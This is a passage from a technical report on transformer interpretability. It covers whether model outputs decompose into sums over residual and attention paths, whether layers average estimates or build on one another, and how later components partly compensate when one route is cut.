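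Training can build sparse routes without starting from a dense model. DeepSeek trained the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) with sparse attention from the beginning, and some of its layers reuse the selections of earlier ones. The base model matched the larger V4 model's knowledge, reasoning and coding abilities with a third of the parameters, though DeepSeek partly credits better training data. We therefore can't infer what a dense model contains from a good sparse model alone.

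*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the need for fine-tuning as the main limitation of this kind of sparse training. It is also the main obstacle to using the results as evidence about the original model, since 1.2 million further steps leave plenty of time for new routes to form. One could test for this by recording which gates are open in the sparse GPT-2 for each text, then applying the same pattern to the original GPT-2 with its weights unchanged. If the loss stayed low, the routes were already there. A high loss would suggest that they formed during post-training, provided the loss was high both with and without rescaling the remaining attention weights to sum to one.

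## Can a transformer's output be written as a sum over paths?

A transformer's output can be written exactly as a sum over paths only if the model is simplified or part of its behaviour is held fixed. Otherwise, the feed-forward layers and attention weights depend on the combined input from several paths, so removing one path can change what the others contribute. The routes therefore can't be assumed to work independently.

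A sum is also different from an ensemble, whose members can each do the whole task. If four paths each contribute 1 to a total score of 4, none of them can produce that score without the others.

### Image networks as collections of paths

The idea that a deep network is an ensemble of its own paths comes from research on image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied stacks of blocks that each add their output to their input, as the layers of a transformer do. For an input $y_0$ and three blocks, the output is

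$$y_3=y_0+f_1(y_0)+f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big)+f_3\Big(y_0+f_1(y_0)+f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big)\Big)$$

Information can pass through each block or skip it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ residual paths. Of these, $\binom{n}{k}$ pass through $k$ blocks, so path length follows a binomial distribution. The main network had 110 layers in 54 blocks, so its average path passed through 27 blocks, and over 95% of paths passed through 19 to 35.

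Deleting a block while keeping its skip connection removes half of all paths. When Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from the trained network, its error on small photographs hardly changed, though it rose modestly if the block was one that lowers the image's resolution. Deleting any layer from a network without skip connections reduced it to guessing. When they deleted 10 random blocks from the network with skip connections, the error was about 20%, compared with 6% for a complete network of this kind, and deleting 20 made it much worse. The error also rose smoothly as they swapped more pairs of blocks, which put the blocks in orders that had never occurred in training.

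The number of paths poorly explains this smooth decline, which Veit and colleagues see as a sign of an ensemble. Deleting 10 blocks leaves $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper's figure is one in a million). By the error formula for averages, an ensemble of $2^{44}$ equally good members should do practically as well as one of $2^{54}$, yet the error more than tripled. A simpler explanation is that each block makes a small correction, and the network gets worse as it loses more of these corrections.

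The paths are not equally important, however, and deletion mostly removes long ones. After 10 deletions, 34% of the paths through 5 blocks survive, but only 1.5% of those through 17 and 0.04% of those through 27. To find out which lengths matter, Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights. Unlike the output, the gradient splits exactly into paths, because it is a product:

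$$\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial y_0}=(I+J_n)\cdots(I+J_2)(I+J_1)$$

Here $J_i$ holds the derivatives of block $i$, and multiplying out the brackets gives one term per path. The gradient along a path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in the path. Veit and colleagues multiplied the average gradient size for each path length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks. Each block has two layers, so these paths are 10 to 34 layers deep. They make up 0.45% of all paths.

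The multiplication assumes that the gradients of equally long paths all point the same way. If they partly cancel, the total gradient shrinks most at the lengths with the most paths, so the effective paths would be even shorter.

Veit and colleagues also trained a new network using a random 23 of its 54 blocks for each batch, which reduced the average path length to 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant. Long paths are therefore not necessary for training. But each batch used a different set of blocks, so, as with SSA, no fixed set of paths was trained alone. All these experiments also used image networks, so deletion has to be tested separately in language models.

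### Why the paths don't add up

Take a network with two blocks and an input of $x=1$. The first block is $f(x)=x$, and the second is $g(z)=\max(0,\,z-1.5)$, which gives nothing unless its input is above 1.5. The first block raises the total to 2. The second then adds $g(2)=0.5$, for an output of 2.5. Running the four residual paths separately gives something else:

| Residual path | Its output alone |
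|---|---|
| Skip both blocks | 1 |
| First block only | $f(1)=1$ |
| Second block only | $g(1)=0$ |
| Both blocks | $g(f(1))=0$ |
| **Sum** | **2** |

The second block receives a signal of 1 from the input and another 1 from the first block. Neither signal exceeds the block's threshold alone, but their sum does, so the missing 0.5 can't be attributed to any single path.

The sum can also be too large. If the second block were $\min(z,1)$, the network would output 3, but the four paths would add up to 4, because either signal alone is enough to bring the block to its limit. This case matters most for alternative routes. Two signals that can each produce the full effect are interchangeable because their effects don't add.

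The layers of a transformer cannot be multiplied out like brackets in algebra. If $A$ is the attention part and $F$ the feed-forward part, one layer gives $x+A(x)+F(x+A(x))$, ignoring normalisation. The last term would split into $F(x)+F(A(x))$ only if $F$ were linear.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes several equivalent ways to draw a transformer. The usual drawing shows a stack of layers along the residual stream. A "factorised" drawing links each component directly to every earlier one. A "treeified" drawing separates every path from input to output, as Veit and colleagues do, by copying each component once for every route from it to the output. The tree represents the computation accurately, but its branches meet inside nonlinear components, so the output isn't the sum of what the branches would produce alone.

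The residual stream is still the sum of the embedding and what each block added. In the example, this is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. A network with $n$ blocks has only $n+1$ such terms, and each block's term depends on the blocks before it.

This dependence affects the results of removing part of the network. Deleting the first block lowers the output from 2.5 to 1, because the second block no longer reaches its threshold. Cutting only the link between the two blocks lowers it to 2. A path can remain after a deletion but contribute something different. The path through the second block alone still exists after the first block is deleted, but the second block's output drops from 0.5 to 0.

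### How far real networks are from a sum

In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two trained image networks with every combination of their blocks. This gave 256 sub-networks for ResNet-18, which has 8 blocks, and 65,536 for ResNet-34, which has 16. They averaged the outputs of each network's sub-networks. The average picked the same class as the full network on 0.6% of images for ResNet-18 and 2.5% for ResNet-34, so neither network behaves like an average of its sub-networks.

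Summing the sub-networks' outputs also failed, but this result is less informative because the path that skips every block is part of all 256 sub-networks. The sum would count that path 256 times even if every block were linear.

An exact sum is possible if its terms include interactions. Let $v(T)$ be the output when only the blocks in the set $T$ are switched on. The interaction of a set $S$ is

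$$\Delta_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

and the interactions of all sets, including the empty one, add up to the full output. In the two-block example, the output is 1 with neither block, 2 with the first, 1 with the second and 2.5 with both. The interaction of the two blocks is therefore 2.5 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 0.5, exactly the amount that the path sum missed. In a linear network, $\Delta_S$ is the contribution of the path through the blocks in $S$. In any other network, it measures what those blocks do together beyond what smaller groups of them do.

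Yan and colleagues found that the total squared size of interactions was largest for groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and groups of ten in ResNet-34. This may mostly reflect erratic behavior in these fairly shallow networks once they have lost several blocks, rather than heavy dependence among the blocks. Unrelated random outputs from the 256 sub-networks of ResNet-18 would produce a similar pattern. An interaction among $k$ blocks combines $2^k$ outputs, so the total squared size for groups of $k$ would be proportional to $\binom{8}{k}2^k$. That peaks at five and six blocks, with 72% of the total in groups of four to six, compared with a measured share of 72–75%. For the 16 blocks of ResNet-34, random outputs would put the peak at eleven.

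The networks' outputs come closer to a sum over paths when each block changes its input less. Yan and colleagues prove that, for smooth networks, multiplying every block's output by a small factor $\lambda$ shrinks an interaction among $k$ blocks about as fast as $\lambda^k$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the average size of the interacting groups in ResNet-18 fell from 5.0 blocks to 1.1. But making ResNet-18 nearly additive in this way also makes it a different classifier, since even at $\lambda=0.8$ its predictions changed on 27% of images.

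Paths can depend on one another even when their sum is exact. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) studies small changes inside transformers, for which a path sum is exact, and follows four kinds of path: past both parts of a layer, through attention only, through the feed-forward part only, and through both. In an image transformer, the path through both parts strongly opposed the other three. Two of the six pairs of paths consistently opposed each other in this model and two language models. When two paths nearly cancel, removing one can change the output more than removing both.

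### Where the sum is exact

If every block is linear, a network with $L$ blocks is exactly the sum of its $2^L$ residual paths. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024) extends this to nonlinear networks by approximating how each block responds to each of the signals it receives, which gives a set of path terms plus a remainder. In the paper's tests on language models, the remainder was sometimes small, but in general it doesn't vanish as the approximation gets finer. The method uses adjustable weights to divide a block's response among its inputs. Every choice of weights gives the same total once the remainder is included, so how much credit a path gets is partly a matter of convention.

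Holding the nonlinear decisions fixed for one input also gives an exact sum. In the two-block example, the second block is above its threshold, where it computes $z-1.5$. With the block fixed in that state, each of the four paths contributes 1 and the threshold contributes −1.5, which gives the correct output of 2.5. This sum describes what happened on that input but doesn't predict the effect of deleting a block. Without the first block, the fixed sum is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, but the real network outputs 1 because its second block switches off.

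Elhage and colleagues use the same idea for attention. They imagine running a transformer once to record its attention matrices, then running it again with those matrices held fixed. If the model has no feed-forward parts, and layer normalisation is ignored, its token scores become a linear function of the input tokens. Let $X$ hold the embeddings, one per row, and let $M_h$ be the learned matrix that a head $h$ applies to what it reads. After two layers, the residual stream is

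$$X+\sum_h A^{(1)}_hXM^{(1)}_h+\sum_{h'}A^{(2)}_{h'}XM^{(2)}_{h'}+\sum_{h,h'}A^{(2)}_{h'}A^{(1)}_hXM^{(1)}_hM^{(2)}_{h'}$$

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. The terms are the embeddings, each head acting alone, and each pair of heads acting in sequence. With 12 heads in each of the two layers, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. The product $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ describes the channels, so each pair of heads has its own set of channels.

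The sum is exact, but much of the interaction between layers is hidden in its attention matrices. Elhage and colleagues removed all the paired terms from a small two-layer model while keeping the attention matrices fixed, and its predictions got only slightly worse. Yet the model's most powerful mechanism needs both layers. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. An induction head in the second layer uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace, the model can then predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again.

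The first-layer head affects which positions the induction head attends to, but this effect is contained in $A^{(2)}$, so the path sum attributes the copying to the induction head alone. Deleting the first-layer head from the running model would change $A^{(2)}$, and the induction head could no longer attend to the right position.

Researchers can include feed-forward layers in the sum by replacing them with transcoders, which approximate the layers using a small number of active units at a time. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that the resulting computation graph is strictly linear for a given input. The sum is therefore exact for the replacement model, but only for that input.

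### Long paths lose information

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, prove a path decomposition for attention-only networks of any depth. Apart from a constant term, the output is

$$\sum_{\text{path}}P_{\text{path}}\,X\,W_{\text{path}}$$

Here $P_{\text{path}}$ is the product of the attention matrices along the path, and $W_{\text{path}}$ is the product of the learned matrices. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads and no skip connections, there are $H^L$ head paths. Skip connections add paths that bypass some layers, so there are $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths through $l$ heads. For example, a network with six layers and two heads per layer has 729 paths, of which 12 pass through one head and 64 through six.

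Dong and colleagues then show that the vectors at different positions converge along a long path. A head replaces each position's vector with a weighted average of several, which tends to make the positions more alike. Similar positions also attend in similar ways, so the next layer evens them out faster. In the limit, all positions hold the same vector and the model can no longer distinguish them, which is called rank collapse.

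The proof covers networks that have no skip connections or feed-forward parts and whose weights are limited in size. It bounds the difference between positions after each layer by a constant times the cube of the difference before it. If that constant were 1, a difference of 0.5 would shrink to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. BERT and two similar language models collapsed quickly when Dong and colleagues removed their skip connections. With skip connections, short paths remain, and the positions stay distinct.

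Dong and colleagues compared the paths directly by training small transformers to memorise random labels, sort letters and find the outermost of a set of points. They then tested accuracy using only the combined output of randomly chosen paths of one length. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. Paths that skipped every layer were also useless, probably because they carry no information from other positions.

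Dong and colleagues conclude that transformers behave like ensembles of shallow networks, but they describe the members as interdependent because each head belongs to many paths. The attention matrices add a further dependence. Even a shallow path that uses only one head in the sixth layer depends on the first five layers, because they help determine where that head attends. Long paths could therefore be important for directing attention even if they carry little useful content.

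Researchers still disagree about whether layer normalisation affects the collapse. Dong and colleagues argue that it plays no role. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, reject this and show that the outcome depends on the value matrices. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) again finds that normalisation itself neither prevents nor speeds up the collapse. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues also prove that sparse or local attention can slow the collapse, so long channels might keep more information in a model that samples nearby connections, as SSA does, than in one with full attention.

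### Learning ties the paths together

*Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, 2024) examines how training distributes the computation among paths, which a path sum alone does not show. It studies a simplified transformer whose output is exactly a weighted sum over all $H^L$ head paths. The attention matrices along each path $\pi$ mix the input's positions, producing that path's own version of the input, $\xi^\pi$.

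Their theory describes the trained network by its kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are for the network's purposes. To predict the label of a new input, the network in effect combines the labels of the training examples according to these similarities. The kernel is a sum over pairs of paths:

$$\mathcal{K}(x,x')=\frac{1}{H^L}\sum_{\pi,\pi'}U^{\pi\pi'}\,C_{\pi\pi'}(x,x')$$

The term $C_{\pi\pi'}$ compares what path $\pi$ delivers for one input with what path $\pi'$ delivers for the other. $U^{\pi\pi'}$ determines how much this comparison counts and equals the average overlap between the two paths' learned weights. With two layers and two heads per layer, there are 4 head paths, so $U$ has 16 entries.

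If the network is extremely wide compared with the number of training examples, only the entries that pair a path with itself are nonzero, and all of them are equal. The paths are then uncorrelated and count equally, whether or not they help. In narrower networks, learning makes some paths count more than others and correlates their weights.

Tiberi and colleagues illustrate this with sequences of 30 noisy tokens. A hidden state behind the tokens switches between two values at each step, with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7, and the network has to say which. They set up one head in each layer to be useful and gave the other head in each layer random query and key weights. These are the four resulting paths:

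| Path | Accuracy alone | Effect when combined with the good path |
|---|---|---|
| Good | about 94% | – |
| Denoising | about 50% (chance) | Makes it more robust to noise |
| Two adversarial paths | about 50% each | Make it worse |

A narrow network learned to suppress the adversarial paths and gave the good and denoising paths negatively correlated weights. A very wide network did not suppress the adversarial paths, which reduced its accuracy below that of the good path alone. The advantage of correlating the good and denoising paths became clearer when the tokens were noisier.

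A path that is useless alone can help when combined with another. Suppose the right answer is +1, but one path delivers it with noise of −1.5, for a total of −0.5, which has the wrong sign. If a second path delivers only that noise, which by itself carries no information about the answer, subtracting it recovers +1.

This result is strong evidence against treating paths as independent. The denoising path can't do the task itself and helps only when the good path is present. A search for sets of paths that can each do the task alone would discard it, even though the network performs better with it. Sharing heads alone doesn't explain the correlations, because paths in a very wide network also share heads, yet their weights stay uncorrelated.

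The same pattern appeared in a more realistic task. A network with two layers and four heads per layer was given two labelled images and had to pick the one that matched a third. Using the theory, Tiberi and colleagues found strong correlations, mostly between paths that used the same first-layer head. They saw a similar structure in a network trained in the ordinary way, with all its weights free to change.

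They then scored each head by adding up the sizes of all the entries of $U$ that involved it, and removed the heads with the lowest scores. Removing two of the eight heads, a quarter of the network's parameters, hardly affected its accuracy on new characters of the kind it had trained on, and slightly improved its accuracy on pictures of clothing. This left 8 of the 16 head paths if the two heads were in the same layer, and 9 if they weren't. Removing about half the head paths therefore did little harm to accuracy, but these were the least important paths according to the theory, so they may have been contributing little anyway.

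Several simplifications limit how well this theory applies to ordinary transformers. The model has no skip connections or feed-forward parts. Its heads compute their attention from the original input instead of the previous layer's output, so one head can't direct another's attention, and induction heads of the kind described above can't form. The theory also takes the query and key weights as given and explains only how the network learns to combine the paths they define. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a related theory that includes learning the query and key weights, but its extension to several layers allows only one head per layer. Without skip connections, this leaves only one path through the heads, so there are no interactions between paths to study.

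## Do layers average similar estimates or build on one another?

Layers probably do both. In most language models researchers have examined, many middle layers seem to make small corrections whose errors partly cancel. But the first and last layers have distinct functions, and problems with ordered steps require some layers to use the results of earlier ones. Even if most layers average, this is weak evidence about alternative routes, because a layer can improve a prediction without reading from another position.

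### Three accounts of depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three accounts of what an extra layer does. The first is composition, in which each layer builds a new level out of earlier results, as in the small transformer that added the digits first and then the carry. The second is smooth refinement, in which the layers take small steps along a single curve from input to prediction. The third is ensemble averaging, which extends Veit and colleagues' view of image networks. In this account, many layers each roughly estimate the same thing, and the residual stream sums their estimates.

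The accounts differ in what they predict for the hidden state, which is the vector at one position after a given layer, and for the part of the loss that more layers would remove:

| | Composition | Smooth refinement | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Simple inputs stop changing early | Small, even updates in similar directions | Small, even updates in mostly unrelated directions |
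| Effect of adding layers | New levels on top of the old ones | Smaller steps | Smaller contributions from each layer |
| Loss from limited depth | Depends on the data | Falls as $1/\ell^3$ | Falls as $1/\ell$ |

Here $\ell$ is the number of layers. Doubling the depth reduces this part of the loss to half its value under averaging and to an eighth under smooth refinement.

### Where the exponents come from

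Under averaging, each layer supplies $1/\ell$ of the required change, plus an error that is also scaled by $1/\ell$. If the errors are independent and have a typical size of 1 before scaling, they add up to about $\sqrt{\ell}\times 1/\ell = 1/\sqrt{\ell}$. The loss is lowest when the total error is zero, so for small errors the increase in loss is proportional to the square of the total error, and therefore to $1/\ell$. This is the error formula for averages whose errors have no shared part.

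Under smooth refinement, the error comes from following a curve in straight steps. Each of the $\ell$ steps covers $1/\ell$ of the curve and misses it by an amount proportional to $1/\ell^2$. If these errors are independent, their total scales as $\sqrt{\ell}\times 1/\ell^2 = 1/\ell^{3/2}$, and the loss, which scales as the square of the total error, falls as $1/\ell^3$. If they all point the same way, their total scales as $1/\ell$ and the loss falls as $1/\ell^2$.

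Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the 128-layer network used the same weights in every layer, its hidden states followed a smooth curve, and the smaller networks' exponent started near 1 and rose to about 3 during training. When each of its layers had independent random weights, the hidden states did not follow a smooth curve, and the exponent stayed near 1.

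They also changed each block to estimate the midpoint of its step, a standard way to follow a curve more accurately. This raised the exponent to about 4 in the smooth case and left it near 1 in the other. The same change could help distinguish the two accounts in language models.

### What Liu and colleagues found in language models

Liu and colleagues ran 2 million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, a language model with 24 layers, and measured the angle by which each layer turned the hidden state. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and most middle layers turned it by much less. For 99.6% of tokens, the pattern was close to an ideal one in which every middle layer turns the hidden state by about 26 degrees. For the other 0.4%, the hidden state hardly changed in the middle layers, and the tokens in this group that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens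 of documents.

In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the vector less on average, roughly in inverse proportion to the model's depth. This counts against strict composition, in which extra layers should add new levels and leave the existing ones mostly unchanged. Neighbouring updates were also only weakly correlated, which fits averaging better than smooth refinement. Qwen-2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar results, although the last layer of the OPT models turned the vector less.

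These angles measure how a hidden state moves, not what the layers compute, so layers with quite different functions could also produce even turns in unrelated directions. The directions don't cleanly separate averaging from smooth refinement either, because neighbouring updates were far from parallel even in the small networks that had learned a smooth curve.

The loss provides separate evidence. Liu and colleagues assumed that it has one part for each limited resource:

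$$L=L_0+a\,m^{-\alpha}+b\,\ell^{-\beta}+c\,D^{-\gamma}$$

Here $m$ is the width (the number of entries in a hidden state), $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid. They fitted this formula to 203 training runs from the Chinchilla study of model scaling, after excluding the 40 runs with the highest loss. The depth exponent $\beta$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, and the formula matched the measured losses to within 0.4% on average. When they left the first and last layers out of the count, the exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2.

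The fit is consistent with averaging and far from the exponent of 3 for smooth refinement. The width exponent was 0.98. If the depth and width exponents are both 1, the best width is proportional to depth, and the number of parameters grows as the cube of depth. The loss should then fall as the inverse cube root of model size, which would explain the exponent of 0.34 found in the original Chinchilla study.

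There are two reasons for caution. The deeper Chinchilla models were also wider, so the fit relies on the assumed formula to separate the effects of depth and width. An exponent near 1 can also come from smooth refinement if training is incomplete, as it did early in the small-network experiment. Training in that experiment was slowest when the network had to learn to put most of the probability on a few outcomes, and some of those runs had not converged after 80,000 steps. Language models often make such predictions, and developers usually stop training before the loss levels off. Liu and colleagues consider smooth refinement unlikely because it should produce an exponent of 3 after convergence, but that argument is weaker for models that haven't converged.

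### Averaging in attention layers

The small networks in that study had no attention, so their layers couldn't read from other positions. In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity in Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, networks with attention but no feed-forward parts.

Their models received a long list of vectors with numerical labels, followed by a query vector without one. In the easy task, the model had to find the vector that matched the query and copy its label, much as an induction head copies a token. In the hard task, it had to find the two vectors most similar to the query and average their labels. If these were 7 and 9, the answer would be 8. Peng and colleagues compared ordinary softmax attention with linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights:

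| | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Loss falls with depth, with exponents from 1.1 to 3.3 depending on the data | One layer is enough |
| Hard task | Loss levels off after one or two layers | Loss falls towards a floor roughly as $1/L$ |

Linear attention can't single out the relevant vectors, so on the easy task its first few layers learned the directions in which the data varied most, and it needed many more layers to learn the rest. Softmax attention can attend directly to the matching vector. On the hard task, softmax attention has to give exactly half its weight to each of two vectors and none to the others. A single layer can't do this reliably for every list, but several imperfect layers together do better.

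The error formula for averages applies here with layers as the predictors, so the loss on the hard task is $C+(A-C)/L$, where $C$ is the error that the layers share. This alone doesn't imply that the loss falls as $1/L$, because $A$ and $C$ could change with depth. In the experiments, both $C$ and $A-C$ settled to constants as depth increased, so the loss falls toward $C$ as averaging reduces the errors that differ between layers.

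The layers did more than repeat one another. On 10,240 new lists, a one-layer model was slightly more accurate on its best lists than a 256-layer model was on its own best, but much less accurate on its worst. Peng and colleagues suggest that different layers compensate for each other's failures on different inputs, and might specialise if the inputs fell into clear types.

However, the design forced the layers to work in parallel. Every layer read the same unchanged list, and the model averaged their results. The experiment therefore can't show whether training would favour averaging if layers could build on one another.

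Peng and colleagues relaxed the design in three ways, one at a time. The loss on the hard task still fell roughly as $1/L$ at larger depths when vectors and labels shared one residual stream, or when each layer had its own value matrix. The most informative change allowed the items in the list to read from one another between layers. With this change, the loss still followed the $1/L$ trend when the model had to average two labels, but it levelled off after a few layers when the model had to average sixteen.

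The attention patterns explain the difference. With two labels, each item in the list read almost entirely from itself, so later layers received nothing new. With sixteen, each item read broadly from all the others, and later layers used this mixture to subtract unwanted background from their own reads. So the layers built on one another when this was possible and useful, and the model then no longer needed many layers to average. Peng and colleagues think that many language tasks resemble the two-label case because only a few earlier tokens matter, but they haven't tested this on ordinary text.

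### Deleting and swapping layers

If middle layers make similar estimates, a trained model should still predict well when one of them is removed or their order is changed. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested both changes in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, using GPT-2 and Pythia models without any retraining. Deleting one layer or swapping two neighbours left 72–95% of the original accuracy. Deleting or moving the first layer, however, ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

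Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbouring layers does less harm than deleting one. They suggest that skip connections allow training to form an ensemble of shallow sub-networks, as in image networks. But small updates would be enough to explain the result, whether the layers average similar estimates or build on one another. Suppose that each of the two layers changes the hidden state by 10%. Deleting one removes a 10% change. Swapping them keeps both changes and affects only how each layer responds to the other, which might amount to 10% of 10%, or 1%.

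*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured how skipping one layer changes the output of later layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect on later layers. Layers in the second half had little effect on one another, although they were about as important for the final prediction as those in the first half. Layers in the first half therefore seem more likely to build on one another, while those in the second half could be averaging similar estimates or making different corrections that don't depend on one another.

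Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the two models' middle layers. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers, taking smaller steps. Averaging would produce this pattern too, because halfway through either model, half of the estimates would have been added to the residual stream.

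### Do harder problems use more layers?

Averaging can't replace steps that depend on one another. Suppose Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. To work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter, a model has to combine two relationships. A longer chain may need the result of one combination for the next. If models work through these combinations in sequence within a single prediction, longer chains should use more layers.

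Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this. The layers that mattered were no deeper for questions with more steps or for harder mathematics problems. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion with Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the depth at which layers stop mainly erasing information from the residual stream and start strengthening what is already there. This was usually 55–75% of the way through the model, regardless of its size. The change came no deeper for competition mathematics than for everyday language, and no deeper in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

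Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 28-layer model, one of their measures placed the change at layer 20 on one task and at layer 1 on another.

More recent evidence suggests instead that layers build on one another. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested models on stories containing chains of 2 to 10 family relationships. They decoded each layer's hidden state as if it came from the last layer, to see where the right answer first appeared. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. The researchers then changed one relationship in a story and restored the original hidden state at one position and layer at a time, to trace where information about that relationship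 went. On longer chains, models generally began moving information between positions at earlier layers and used more layers to do it. These effects were clearer in models fine-tuned on the task.

The studies may disagree because they averaged over different tokens. Curth and colleagues measured only the prediction of each story's one-word answer. Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues averaged over longer answers, in which many tokens may be easy. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found large differences in depth between tokens of the same answer. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a three-token fact, such as a city's full name, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Averaging over such an answer could hide the extra depth its first token needed.

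The number of ordered steps may also grow more slowly than the length of the chain. A model that combines neighbouring relationships in pairs needs one round for two relationships, two for four and three for eight. Going from four to eight would add one round, which might take only a layer or two.

Training also seems to affect whether layers build on one another. When Csordás and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. Ordinary transformers can therefore learn to use their depth this way, even if pretraining on general text encourages it only weakly.

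### Groups of layers with different jobs

Layers can both average and compose if they form groups, with similar layers within each group and a different function for each group. Liu and colleagues allow for this, and think a deeper model mostly has larger groups rather than more of them, so the loss would still fall roughly as $1/\ell$.

Lad and colleagues propose four such groups. The earliest layers join word fragments into words and names, and the next ones compute features of the text. Later layers turn these features into candidate predictions, and the final ones adjust the probabilities. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are fuzzy and the stages overlap.

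Gupta and colleagues found a similar division in multiple-choice questions. By the middle layers, the valid options had become the top predictions, and the later layers chose between them. To test this, they took hidden states from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted them into a model answering a question with options A to D. The model still gave one of the letters after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. Some shift would be likely under any account, because a late insertion leaves fewer layers to undo the change. The stronger evidence is that the switch was abrupt and came at about the depth where the valid options became the top predictions.

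Gupta and colleagues also found that words such as "the" became the top prediction around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. This is compatible with the even updates for 99.6% of tokens, because the studies measured different things. A hidden state can keep changing direction after its top prediction has settled, perhaps because later layers are adjusting the other probabilities or storing information for later tokens.

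Liu and colleagues looked for groups of layers directly, using the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". They added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that Pythia-12B no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored the original hidden state at one position and layer at a time. Restoring it at "Space Needle" helped recover the prediction in a group of earlier layers, and restoring it at "downtown" helped in a group of later ones. Within each group, the benefit varied irregularly from layer to layer, which they interpret as a sign of noisy, redundant estimates.

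This supports separate stages more than averaging within them. Information that one layer writes into the residual stream can stay there for many layers, so restoring the hidden state at any of them could help even if only one layer produced it. The test also used one sentence in one model, because five smaller models gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without the noise.

### What averaging would mean for routes between positions

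Suppose the position of "it" reads from "chicken" once, in the third layer, and the feed-forward parts of twenty later layers then each estimate the next word. Deleting any one of the twenty would do little harm, but all of them would fail without that read. A model can therefore average over many layers and still have only one route for the information they use.

If attention does the averaging, as in Peng and colleagues' models, many layers read from the same positions, so there are several channels between them. But each read supplies only $1/L$ of the output, so one read alone wouldn't be enough unless something made it larger. Cutting the other reads before the softmax wouldn't enlarge it, because that boosts only reads in the same head. The reads would also share the error $C$, so their mistakes wouldn't be independent.

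One could test for this kind of averaging by removing the attention output from every second middle layer and doubling it in the rest, then swapping the two halves. If the layers average similar reads, the model should do nearly as well with either half as with both. If they build on one another's reads, it should do much worse with either half alone. Repeating the test on the feed-forward parts would show whether the averaging happens there instead.

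The evidence suggests that most computation in the second half of a model happens within each position. Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers for only the earlier tokens of a text. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected the computation at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Later positions therefore make little use of what most of these layers write at earlier positions. Similarly, *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports that, in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, removing only the attention parts of the last layers did far less damage than removing the layers entirely.

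Alternative routes between positions, if they exist, are therefore more likely to be in the first half of a model. Csordás and colleagues found that layers also depend most on one another in that half, so sufficient routes there may be harder to separate.

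## When one route is cut, does another take over?

Another route often takes over, but only in part. When researchers disable an important component of a language model, later components tend to change their output and make up for much of the loss, which is called self-repair. Some of this recovery needs no second route, because it comes from components that normally suppress the answer and now have less to suppress. In the best-studied case where other components do act as substitutes, they replace only the last step of the route and depend on the same earlier steps.

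### Why removing a part can miss its substitute

Suppose two components feed into a third. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three cases. In an AND gate, the third component needs both signals. In an OR gate, either signal is enough. In an ADDER gate, each signal adds its own share. They built all three gates in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads, which gave these outputs:

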